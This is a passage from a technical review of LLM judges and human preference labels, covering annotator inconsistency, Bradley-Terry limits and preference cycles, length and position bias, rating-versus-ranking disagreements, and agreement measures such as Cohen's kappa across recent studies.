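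In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person gave the same stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The classification depends on the researchers' own reading of each case. Since they selected only cases where the scores disagreed, the 44 cases don't show how often repeated scores match.

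The paper briefly extends its argument to LLM judges, listing them with benchmarks, content moderation and other systems that assume a human rating measures something stable. The researchers did not test any judges, so their evidence bears on the human labels that judges learn from and leaves open how judges themselves respond to a rating scale or a forced choice. The explanations they draw on, such as the wish to appear cooperative, are about people, and the same format could distort a model's verdicts less, more or differently.

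### What a single score cannot represent

Some limits don't depend on psychology, because they come from what developers do with the verdicts. Take three answers that a judge or a panel compares equally often. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. This is a cycle, or intransitivity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 70% requires a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so the three rewards would have to satisfy:

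r(A) − r(B) = 0.85

r(B) − r(C) = 0.85

r(C) − r(A) = 0.85

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to about 2.5, so no three rewards can satisfy the equations. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison, even though each comparison had a clear majority. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) makes the same point with a symmetrical game. Its three players must have equal skill, and a Bradley-Terry model leads to poor conclusions about the results.

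Developers may never see the cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zephyr's data keeps only one pair of responses per prompt, which is too few to reveal a cycle. If a developer compares only A with B and B with C, a reward model can fit both results perfectly with a reward gap of 0.85 for each pair. It then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but C actually wins 70% of the time.

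A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator's are coherent. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows that, under a common model of how rankings vary between people, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The theorem counts every cycle, even one among answers that a trained model would rarely write, so it doesn't show how much harm cycles do in practice.

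A single judge with one fixed standard avoids this problem because there are no separate rankings to combine. But Constitutional AI sampled a principle separately for each comparison. If the judge ranked the answers in the three orders above under three different principles, its labels would form the same cycle as the panel's.

Scores fitted to comparisons can rank answers wrongly even when most annotators choose the better answer in every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. In one example, A is the best answer and C the worst, but C's faults are much easier to see beside B than beside A. In one version of this example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives rewards of about 0.98 for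 A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often, even though it usually loses to A.

More generally, Xing argues that annotators may split close to 50–50 either because the answers are equally good or because one is much better in a way they failed to notice, such as when the other contains a subtle factual error. The reward gap under Bradley-Terry is small in both cases. Xing analyses human attention, but the arithmetic applies to any judge that detects some differences more easily than others.

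Statisticians have richer models. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits comparisons into a consistent ranking and a cyclic remainder. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu, Long and colleagues analyse, trains a model to predict the outcome of each comparison directly instead of giving each response a single score. Both approaches can represent cycles, but neither helps if the comparisons are consistent and wrong.

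### Noise, bias and the value of more labels

Noise averages out over many judgements, but bias does not, because it is error in a constant direction. This difference matters a lot for training data, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a long answer is slightly worse than a short one, with a true quality gap (long minus short) of −0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An unbiased judge would choose the long answer sigmoid(−0.5), or 38%, of the time. If the judge adds a bonus of 0.8 for length, the gap becomes −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the judge would choose the worse answer sigmoid(0.3), or 57%, of the time.

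Random error works differently. *ROPO* (2024) explains that research on noisy preference data usually assumes each label has the same chance of flipping. If 20% of labels flip, the better answer's win rate falls from 62% to 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38%, or 57%.

| Kind of error | How often the better answer wins | Reward gap that fits (long minus short) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | −0.5 |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 57% | −0.3 |
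| Length bonus of 0.8 | 43% | 0.3 |

With about 100 independent labels, the majority will favour the better answer around 93% of the time if the only errors are random flips. Under the length bonus, the majority will favour the worse answer, also around 93% of the time. With 1,000 labels, both outcomes are nearly certain. Collecting more labels therefore corrects random errors, but when the labels are biased it only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

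The difference between random flips and a length bias grows when the reward model learns from many prompts. Random flips are unrelated to the text, so the model can't learn a pattern from them, but it can learn a length bias and apply it to every answer. A good fit to Bradley-Terry doesn't rule out bias either. Xing shows that a constant preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits perfectly, because it acts exactly like extra reward.

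Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models could account for such errors, for example with separate parameters for each annotator. They reply that different kinds of response need different treatment, since a developer should discard a non-attitude but fix the instructions if annotators are misreading the question. Xing adds that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a constant preference for something else. A 57% win rate fits a true quality gap of 0.3 with no such preference just as well as a gap of −0.5 with a preference of 0.8.

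Outside information, such as answers of known quality, can break the tie. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of true and false positives into its estimates, but this works only as well as the developer knows those rates.

### Whether human feedback is unbiased

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic data is biased with little noise. By that rule, human labels would be the safer choice for a developer who can afford enough of them, provided that annotators' errors are independent and so cancel out. If the annotators all favour long answers, their majority label will have the same bias as the judge in the calculation.

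The PluriHarms data suggests human error can skew ratings in one direction. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, average ratings should have stayed about the same.

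Part of this may be because an annotator who scores nearly every prompt at 95 will look both strict and consistent, since the scores have little room to vary. The result doesn't establish that the consistent annotators were right about harm, and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. It counts against treating all human error as random, but it provides little evidence on whether people are less biased than LLM judges, the comparison Lambert's rule makes, because no LLM judge rated the same prompts.

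LLM judges can be noisy too, at least when they rate answers one at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings per answer. The ratings varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. Even when judges are consistent, they may be consistently wrong about what engages people. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that LLMs associate with engaging answers with real users' engagement on online platforms. The models' preferences were internally consistent but did not necessarily carry over to real answers, and they may have given too much weight to explicit logical presentation.

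### Asking a judge the same question many times

To detect unstable preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, rewording them and reversing the order of the answers. They acknowledge that this is expensive with people. It is cheap with an LLM judge, and a judge that starts from a fresh prompt each time has no access to its earlier verdicts.

Averaging a judge's scores over both orders of the answers can remove a position bias completely. If the judge in the length example also adds 0.4 to whichever answer comes first, the gap is 0.7 when the long answer comes first and −0.1 when it comes second. The average is 0.3, which no longer includes the position bias but still includes the length bonus, because the long answer is long in either position.

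Repeating an identical question reduces only the random variation in an LLM's answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, divide a model's response into three parts: the value that best fits all its responses, a persistent discrepancy specific to the question, and random variation between calls. They gave six LLMs a customer's preferences and asked what the customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with 15 calls per question. They also asked for the price difference between two items directly. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, this difference and the items' separate prices implied opposite choices, by a margin larger than random variation could explain.

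That experiment was about prices, and no people answered the same questions, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than the annotators they replace. It does show that asking in two formats can reveal that the format matters, but a developer still needs other evidence to decide which verdict is right.

### Whether a model can have a non-attitude

A non-attitude is a response that a person gives without having an opinion, and it often changes when someone repeats the question. Repeating the question is a poor test for an LLM judge run at a temperature of 0, because the judge will usually give the same verdict whether or not anything in the answers supports it.

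Changes that don't alter a question's meaning are more revealing. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reversed the order of the answer options in a survey and changed the required reply format. These changes often shifted the models' responses by more than people from different cultures differ from one another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of taking a side. When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these neutral options 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have hidden this. However, "Depends" can be a reasonable response to a hard moral question, so a neutral answer doesn't always mean that the model has no basis for choosing.

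Developers don't need to settle whether a model has opinions of its own, because they use a judge to estimate something else, such as what people would prefer or what a written standard requires. For their purposes, the equivalent of a non-attitude is a verdict that doesn't depend on the merits of the answers.

Forced choices between equally good answers could do more harm when an LLM judge makes them than when people do. Annotators with no real preference between two stock replies to "Hello" may choose at random, so their labels roughly cancel out. A judge may consistently choose based on a trivial feature, such as an exclamation mark, and the reward model then learns to give higher scores to replies with exclamation marks. A tie option or a soft label near 50% would prevent this if the judge used it when the answers were equally good.

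## Experiments that put the same question as a rating and as a ranking

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether asking for a rating or a ranking changes which answers are preferred. The study collected both from people and from an LLM judge, using the same answers, and counted how often each one's ratings conflicted with its rankings.

### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

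The researchers gathered about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, write five answers to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored each answer individually from 1 to 7 and, in separate prompts, chose the better answer in each pair. Crowdworkers rated and ranked 500 of these pairs under the same guidelines. Each human verdict combined three people's judgements.

To compare the formats, the researchers turned the ratings into rankings, so an answer scored 5 beats one scored 4, and equal scores tie. The judge's ratings and rankings disagreed in 58.0% of 42,000 comparisons, and people's disagreed 59.4% of the time. These figures come from the paper's tables; its introduction swaps the two percentages.

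The tables also show what kind of disagreement occurred:

| Result of the two formats | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In most of the conflicts, about 85% for the judge and 76% for people, one format gave a tie and the other named a winner. Reversals are much rarer, but both formats named a winner in only 23.2% of the judge's comparisons and 41.5% of people's. In those comparisons, the two formats picked opposite winners 38% of the time for the judge and 34% for people, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would give. The figure for people comes from only about 200 comparisons, so its margin of error of six or seven points covers the judge's figure.

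Some agreement would occur even if the ratings and rankings had nothing to do with each other. The judge's ratings produced a tie in 57.4% of pairs, a win for the first answer in 21.6% and a win for the second in 21.0%. Its rankings produced 47.1%, 26.5% and 26.4%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those proportions would match this often:

0.574 × 0.471 + 0.216 × 0.265 + 0.210 × 0.264 ≈ 0.38

The judge's ratings and rankings agreed 42.0% of the time. People's agreed 40.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.06 for the judge and about 0.11 for people, so both were only slightly consistent across formats.

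### Where the ties came from

The ranking prompt let the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, choose only one answer or the other, so it could not declare a tie. Bansal and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a tie recorded for every pair. The 47.1% of rankings recorded as ties therefore measure position bias, although they describe the judge's many ties as hedging. Human annotators could choose "equal" but were told to do so sparingly.

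Ties in the ratings have a different cause. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so two answers to the same instruction often had the same score.

Ties matter less once the verdicts become training data, because developers usually drop them. Of every 100 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings would yield about 43 preference pairs and its rankings about 53. Only 14 would appear in both sets with the same label, and 9 with opposite labels. The format therefore affects which comparisons a reward model is trained on and how some of them are labeled.

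The human result is harder to interpret because 13 people did the rating and 13 others did the ranking, so some of the conflict must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the ranking format by comparing one person's choice with the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and rankings is 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or 63.1%. Changing the format as well as the people therefore seems to have added little disagreement. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since combined verdicts from three people should be steadier than one person's choice, and this could hide some effect of the format. Even so, 59.4% overstates how much the format alone changes human judgements. The judge's figure doesn't have this problem, because a single model at a temperature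 of 0 gave both kinds of verdict.

### Seeing the answers together

Rating and ranking differ in the kind of reply the annotator gives and in whether the annotator sees one answer or two. A smaller experiment in the same paper separates these differences by showing two answers together and asking for a score from 1 to 7 for each. The order of these scores conflicted with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both versions used the same scale, so seeing the answers side by side appears to be enough to change many judgments. UltraFeedback's aspect ratings, which GPT-4 gave with four answers in view, may therefore behave more like rankings than their numerical form suggests.

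Written explanations suggest that liveliness can outweigh compliance with instructions when people compare answers, but not when they rate them separately. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, with several further rules. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one explained that it managed "to make a riddle out of it" while the first was boring. The people who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules. They gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. They complained that the second was too long and broke most of the instructions.

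Reversals were also more common when the answers were close in quality. People's ratings of the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats chose the same winner, and by 1.28 when the formats chose opposite winners. For the judge, the average differences were 1.22 and 1.12.

### Evaluation favours models trained in the same format

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format of the labels affects the final model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

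When people ranked the answers, Alpaca-7B on its own won 33.9% of the time. Using the ratings-trained reward model to select its answers raised this to 39.2%, and using the rankings-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model added 5.0 points and the rankings-trained one 4.3, so the advantage of training on rankings disappeared. The 0.7-point lead for training on ratings is too small to be meaningful, because a win rate based on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about four points.

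With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator and a different type of reward model, the effect appeared in both directions:

| GPT-3.5-Turbo's evaluation | Win rate after training on ratings | Win rate after training on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| By rating | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| By ranking | 43.9% | 47.3% |

The two reward models had different loss functions, which could have caused the pattern, so the researchers converted the ratings into preference pairs and used the same loss for both. The ratings-trained model still did better when answers were rated (46% to 42%) and worse when they were ranked (45% to 47.3%). The labels therefore seem to cause the pattern, though the second difference is small. In another version, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the selected answers, and the differences fell to 1.0 and 1.3 points.

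A developer who trains on rankings and then evaluates with rankings may therefore credit a model with an improvement that would not appear in ratings. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluations, the same judge also supplied the training labels, so some of that pattern could come from the judge's preferences within each format. The human evaluations avoid this problem and show the advantage for training on rankings.

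### Style has more influence in rankings

Later experiments with newer judges test which features of an answer influence judges more when they compare answers side by side. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded each judge's preference between pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They then had only the losing answer rewritten to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more agreeable, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, and asked the judge again. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

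The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges ranked the pair, but in only 9% when they rated each answer from 1 to 7. All four judges showed a similar gap, and larger models were no less likely to change their rankings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its ranking 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

Ratings could look stable simply because they are insensitive, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict. A second dataset had 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. The researchers used it to compare answers that all followed the rules but differed in style. Ratings tied in 85% to 93% of these comparisons, depending on the judge, and rankings tied in only 2% to 7%. A tie was the right verdict because the judges were asked only which answer followed the rules better.

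The researchers then tested whether judges could still detect real faults when giving ratings. They paired an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke some of them, and made only the faulty answer more assertive. When rating, the two largest judges identified the compliant answer about as reliably as before. Rankings became much less accurate, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two rules. So the ratings were not stable merely because the judges failed to notice differences.

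Rankings have an advantage on more ordinary answers. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the formats on 319 adversarial pairs from a test called LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. They also used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label:

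| Judge | Adversarial pairs, rating | Adversarial pairs, ranking | Ordinary pairs, rating | Ordinary pairs, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On the adversarial pairs, the advantage of ratings over rankings shrinks from 16 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. The researchers read the explanations behind 100 wrong rankings. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chose that answer anyway, so the mistake came in weighing the answers against each other.

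Neither experiment had people judge the same pairs in both formats. The peeling question suggests that style can also sway people when they compare answers, but one example can't show how often this happens.

### Scores that are too coarse

Ratings had low accuracy on the ordinary MT-Bench pairs partly because Jeong and colleagues used a single score for each answer, and two answers with the same score tie even when the judge leans towards one of them. Suppose a judge puts 60% probability on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 for one answer, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so the first answer wins if those are used instead.

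Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often a judge's scores tie, using 2,985 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. On a scale of 1 to 9, the most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the weighted scores picked the right winner 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a 99-point scale, ties fell to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly, to 20%, for GPT-4o.

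Weighted scores also narrow the gap between ratings and rankings. On MT-Bench comparisons where the human judges were unanimous, GPT-4o was right about 83% of the time with weighted ratings and 86% to 87% with weighted rankings. This gap is much smaller than the 17 points Jeong and colleagues found, although Wang and colleagues used clearer cases and gave half credit for ties, which also helps the ratings. Llama-3.1-8B did better with ratings than with rankings on RewardBench, 79% against 74% at best.

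*TrustJudge* (2025) likewise attributes conflicts between scores and comparisons to the information lost in whole-number scores, and reduces these conflicts by using the judge's full probability distribution. The same loss may explain many of the ties in the data from Bansal and colleagues. Their judge's ratings were whole numbers bunched at 5 and 6, so two responses could easily have received the same score even when the judge slightly preferred one in a direct comparison. But the lost information doesn't by itself explain why the two formats would produce opposite winners.

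### Changing the scale or repeating the rating

The choice of rating scale also affects the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judge models score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Every scale allowed fractions, so a judge could make equally fine distinctions on all three. The researchers converted the scores to a common range and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match exactly and falls when they differ in order or in level.

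The scale made little difference on tasks with fairly definite criteria. Average agreement across the scales was about 0.95 for judging whether text is toxic and 0.96 for moral choices. For the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, it was 0.74. Individual judges there ranged from 0.48 for Mistral-7B to 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-4o at 0.82. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so random variation between runs may account for some of the difference between scales.

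Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. Li and colleagues therefore favour the 0 to 5 scale, but 0 to 10 gave the best agreement on MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 gave the best agreement on judging sentence similarity. They report consistency from one scale to another only for the models, so the study can't show whether people are more or less sensitive than models to a change of scale.

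A developer can use a judge's probabilities to estimate how much its score would vary if the same question were asked again. The spread of the score distributions that Wang and colleagues report works out at a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B when they answer directly. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Those lower figures probably understate the variation between full repeats, because they assume the same reasoning each time and fresh reasoning could lead to a different score.

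Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lee, Hong and Thorne, who found that a stronger proprietary judge was not necessarily more consistent than a smaller open one when they repeated the evaluation or changed the scale.

### How often rankings form cycles

Rankings can conflict with each other as well as with ratings. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three choices. In a small test on UltraFeedback answers, Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive choices in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. They also had the judges rank three answers at once. Replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on the replaced answer's position in the prompt.

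*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test that needs no human labels, because it checks only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In an easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In a hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Each of 13 judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The researchers then calculated the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

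That number doesn't directly measure cycles. If a judge's verdict on a pair depends on the order of the answers, at least one of the two verdicts has to change, even without a cycle. On the hard version, GPT-5-Chat's verdicts needed 6.70 changes per question. They depended on the order in 43.6% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 6.54 of those changes and leaves only 0.16 for contradictions between pairs.

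The same subtraction for the other judges and for people gives:

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| 13 LLM judges | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.86 |
| People | 0.06 | 1.54 |

These are minimum figures, because a pair whose verdict depends on the order of the answers can count for either one, which can hide a cycle. Even so, contradictions between pairs seem to be rare when the answers differ clearly in quality and more common when they are similar in quality. Most of the inconsistency that Feng and colleagues report comes from the order of the answers.

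The human figures come from 20 graduate students who split the comparisons for 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, and no student judged the same question twice in a row. The result therefore describes a panel. A panel's verdicts can form cycles even when every member is consistent, so the result is not evidence that a typical person is less coherent than an LLM judge.

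Small judges may have a more serious problem with cycles, but the available rates need careful interpretation. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. When the models judged which of six replies in a conversation was most engaging, they report cycles in 44% of triples on average, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would give. But if every pair has exactly one winner, the rate cannot exceed 40%, because six replies contain 20 triples, of which at most 8 can be cycles. The reported rate therefore probably includes some effects of answer order.

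Qian and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each judge separately. Scores based on a judge's plain choices often ranked summaries closer to the human ranking than scores based on its probabilities. Discarding the probabilities generally helped more for judges with more cycles, although Mistral-7B was an exception. Soft labels keep these probabilities and so preserve more of each judgement, but some of that extra detail is noise when the judge is inconsistent.

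### Whether stronger judges depend less on the format

Bansal and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4, and its ratings and rankings conflicted in 50% of cases. Different versions and settings of GPT-3.5-Turbo had conflict rates of 54% to 58%, with a margin of error of four points, so GPT-4 was modestly more consistent.

Feng and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They scored each answer twice, averaged the scores, and checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. The table shows six of their 13 judges:

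| Judge | Formats agree, answers from six models | Formats agree, answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% |

When the answers differ clearly, GPT-5-Chat is much more consistent across formats than the weakest judges. When the answers all come from one model, it is barely more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B. Its 41.5% is also close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42.0% in 2023, which was also measured on answers from a single model. The two experiments used different answers, prompts and rules for ties, so the similar figures don't prove that nothing has improved. Similar answers often receive equal scores, so many of the newer conflicts may be ties instead of reversals, but Feng and colleagues don't report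 the two separately.

Direct comparison makes judges more likely to choose an attractive but wrong answer, and this effect has shrunk most clearly. On one benchmark, it lowered accuracy by 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o. However, the large open models that Tripathi and colleagues tested were still easily swayed by style. The strongest judges also rarely contradict themselves across pairs when answers differ clearly. The conflict between ratings and rankings of similar answers has not clearly shrunk. It is also the effect that people and judges are most likely to share. For both groups, ratings and rankings gave opposite winners in roughly a third of the cases where each format produced a winner, though the human figure includes disagreement between annotators.

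Training often involves comparing similar answers from a single model, which is harder. Even with a strong judge, asking for ratings instead of a ranking can change which of these answers the developer marks as preferred.

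## How often judges agree with people and with known answers

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so researchers check its verdicts against an outside standard. Most studies use human labels, while others use pairs in which one answer is known to be better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Good results on one standard don't guarantee good results on the other.

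### Percentage agreement and kappa

*ShellBench*, a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, shows how the usual measures of agreement work. In *ShellBench* (2026), an LLM judge checked the agents' work against short true-or-false criteria. Human annotators graded a sample of the same criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. For 278 criteria, the results were:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
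| Judge: pass | 186 | 12 |
| Judge: fail | 16 | 64 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 250 of the 278 criteria, or 89.9%. The annotators marked most criteria as passes, so a judge that passed everything without reading it would still have agreed with them 72.7% of the time.

Cohen's kappa (κ), which was only about 0.1 between people's ratings and rankings in the data from Bansal and colleagues, allows for this. Its formula is:

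κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passed 71.2% of the criteria and people passed 72.7%, so chance agreement is 0.712 × 0.727 + 0.288 × 0.273, or about 0.596. Kappa is then (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or 0.75. The judge that passes everything would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. On the safety criteria in the same sample, people gave a pass 87% of the time. The judge agreed with them 90% of the time, the same as its overall rate, but kappa works out to only 0.61. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, also notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. Kappas from different tasks are therefore only roughly comparable.

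### The MT-Bench result

The claim that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They had six models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They then measured how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict, and how often two people did. The results for the first turn of each conversation were:

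| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Leaving out ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people one percentage point less often than people agreed with each other when ties were counted, and three points more often when they were excluded. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 matched the visitors' votes 64% of the time with ties and 87% without.

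The higher figures leave out ties, so the 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, so these figures also exclude the judge's least stable verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's rate, but only about half of its comparisons remained. With ties included, its agreement was 54%.

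Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the models, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Preference training often compares similar answers, for which 70% is a better guide.

### Newer comparisons

Several papers from 2026 report how well a judge agrees with people and how well people agree with each other. *BLUEX v2* covers open-ended answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *NormasTCU* covers the relevance of search results in Brazilian Portuguese. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a judge looks for specific violations in chatbot responses, and in *DeepSurvey*, a judge assesses machine-written survey papers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang audited judges on four datasets and calculated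 a human ceiling for two of them.

| Task | κ, judge and people | κ, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Violations in responses (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Survey papers (*DeepSurvey*) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Search relevance (*NormasTCU*) | 0.32 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| General instructions, best judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.92 |
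| Technical questions, best judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.56 |

People agreed with each other more than with the judge in five of the six cases, though some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. The human figure for *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, comes from only 90 comparisons. The judge did better only on the technical questions, where people agreed with each other relatively little. The MT-Bench result is similar. If chance agreement is 33%, its figures with ties correspond to kappas of about 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for people. Judges seem to match the level of agreement between people most easily where people often disagree.

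The way researchers combine human labels can exaggerate this effect. Suppose three people each give the right label 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, but their majority is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time then agrees with the majority 74% of the time, so it looks better than a person although it is equally accurate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this problem in tests on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes. Where human raters disagreed, comparing judges with a pooled label often made the judges appear to match or surpass people. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing GPT-4 with individual people.

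Judges with similar kappas can also make different kinds of error. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on legal research, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.726 and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. But Gemini wrongly failed answers more than three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. The benchmark's developers chose GPT-5.4 as the judge. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, the judge consistently gave AI-made work higher scores than human experts did. A detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the work. Overrating every answer by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation or change which answer in a pair is preferred, but it would let too many answers through a filter with a fixed pass mark.

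Checking a judge against people also uses some of the human labour the judge was meant to save. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) cut the number of labels needed by about a third with a method for choosing which items people should label.

### Why human labels are a weak standard

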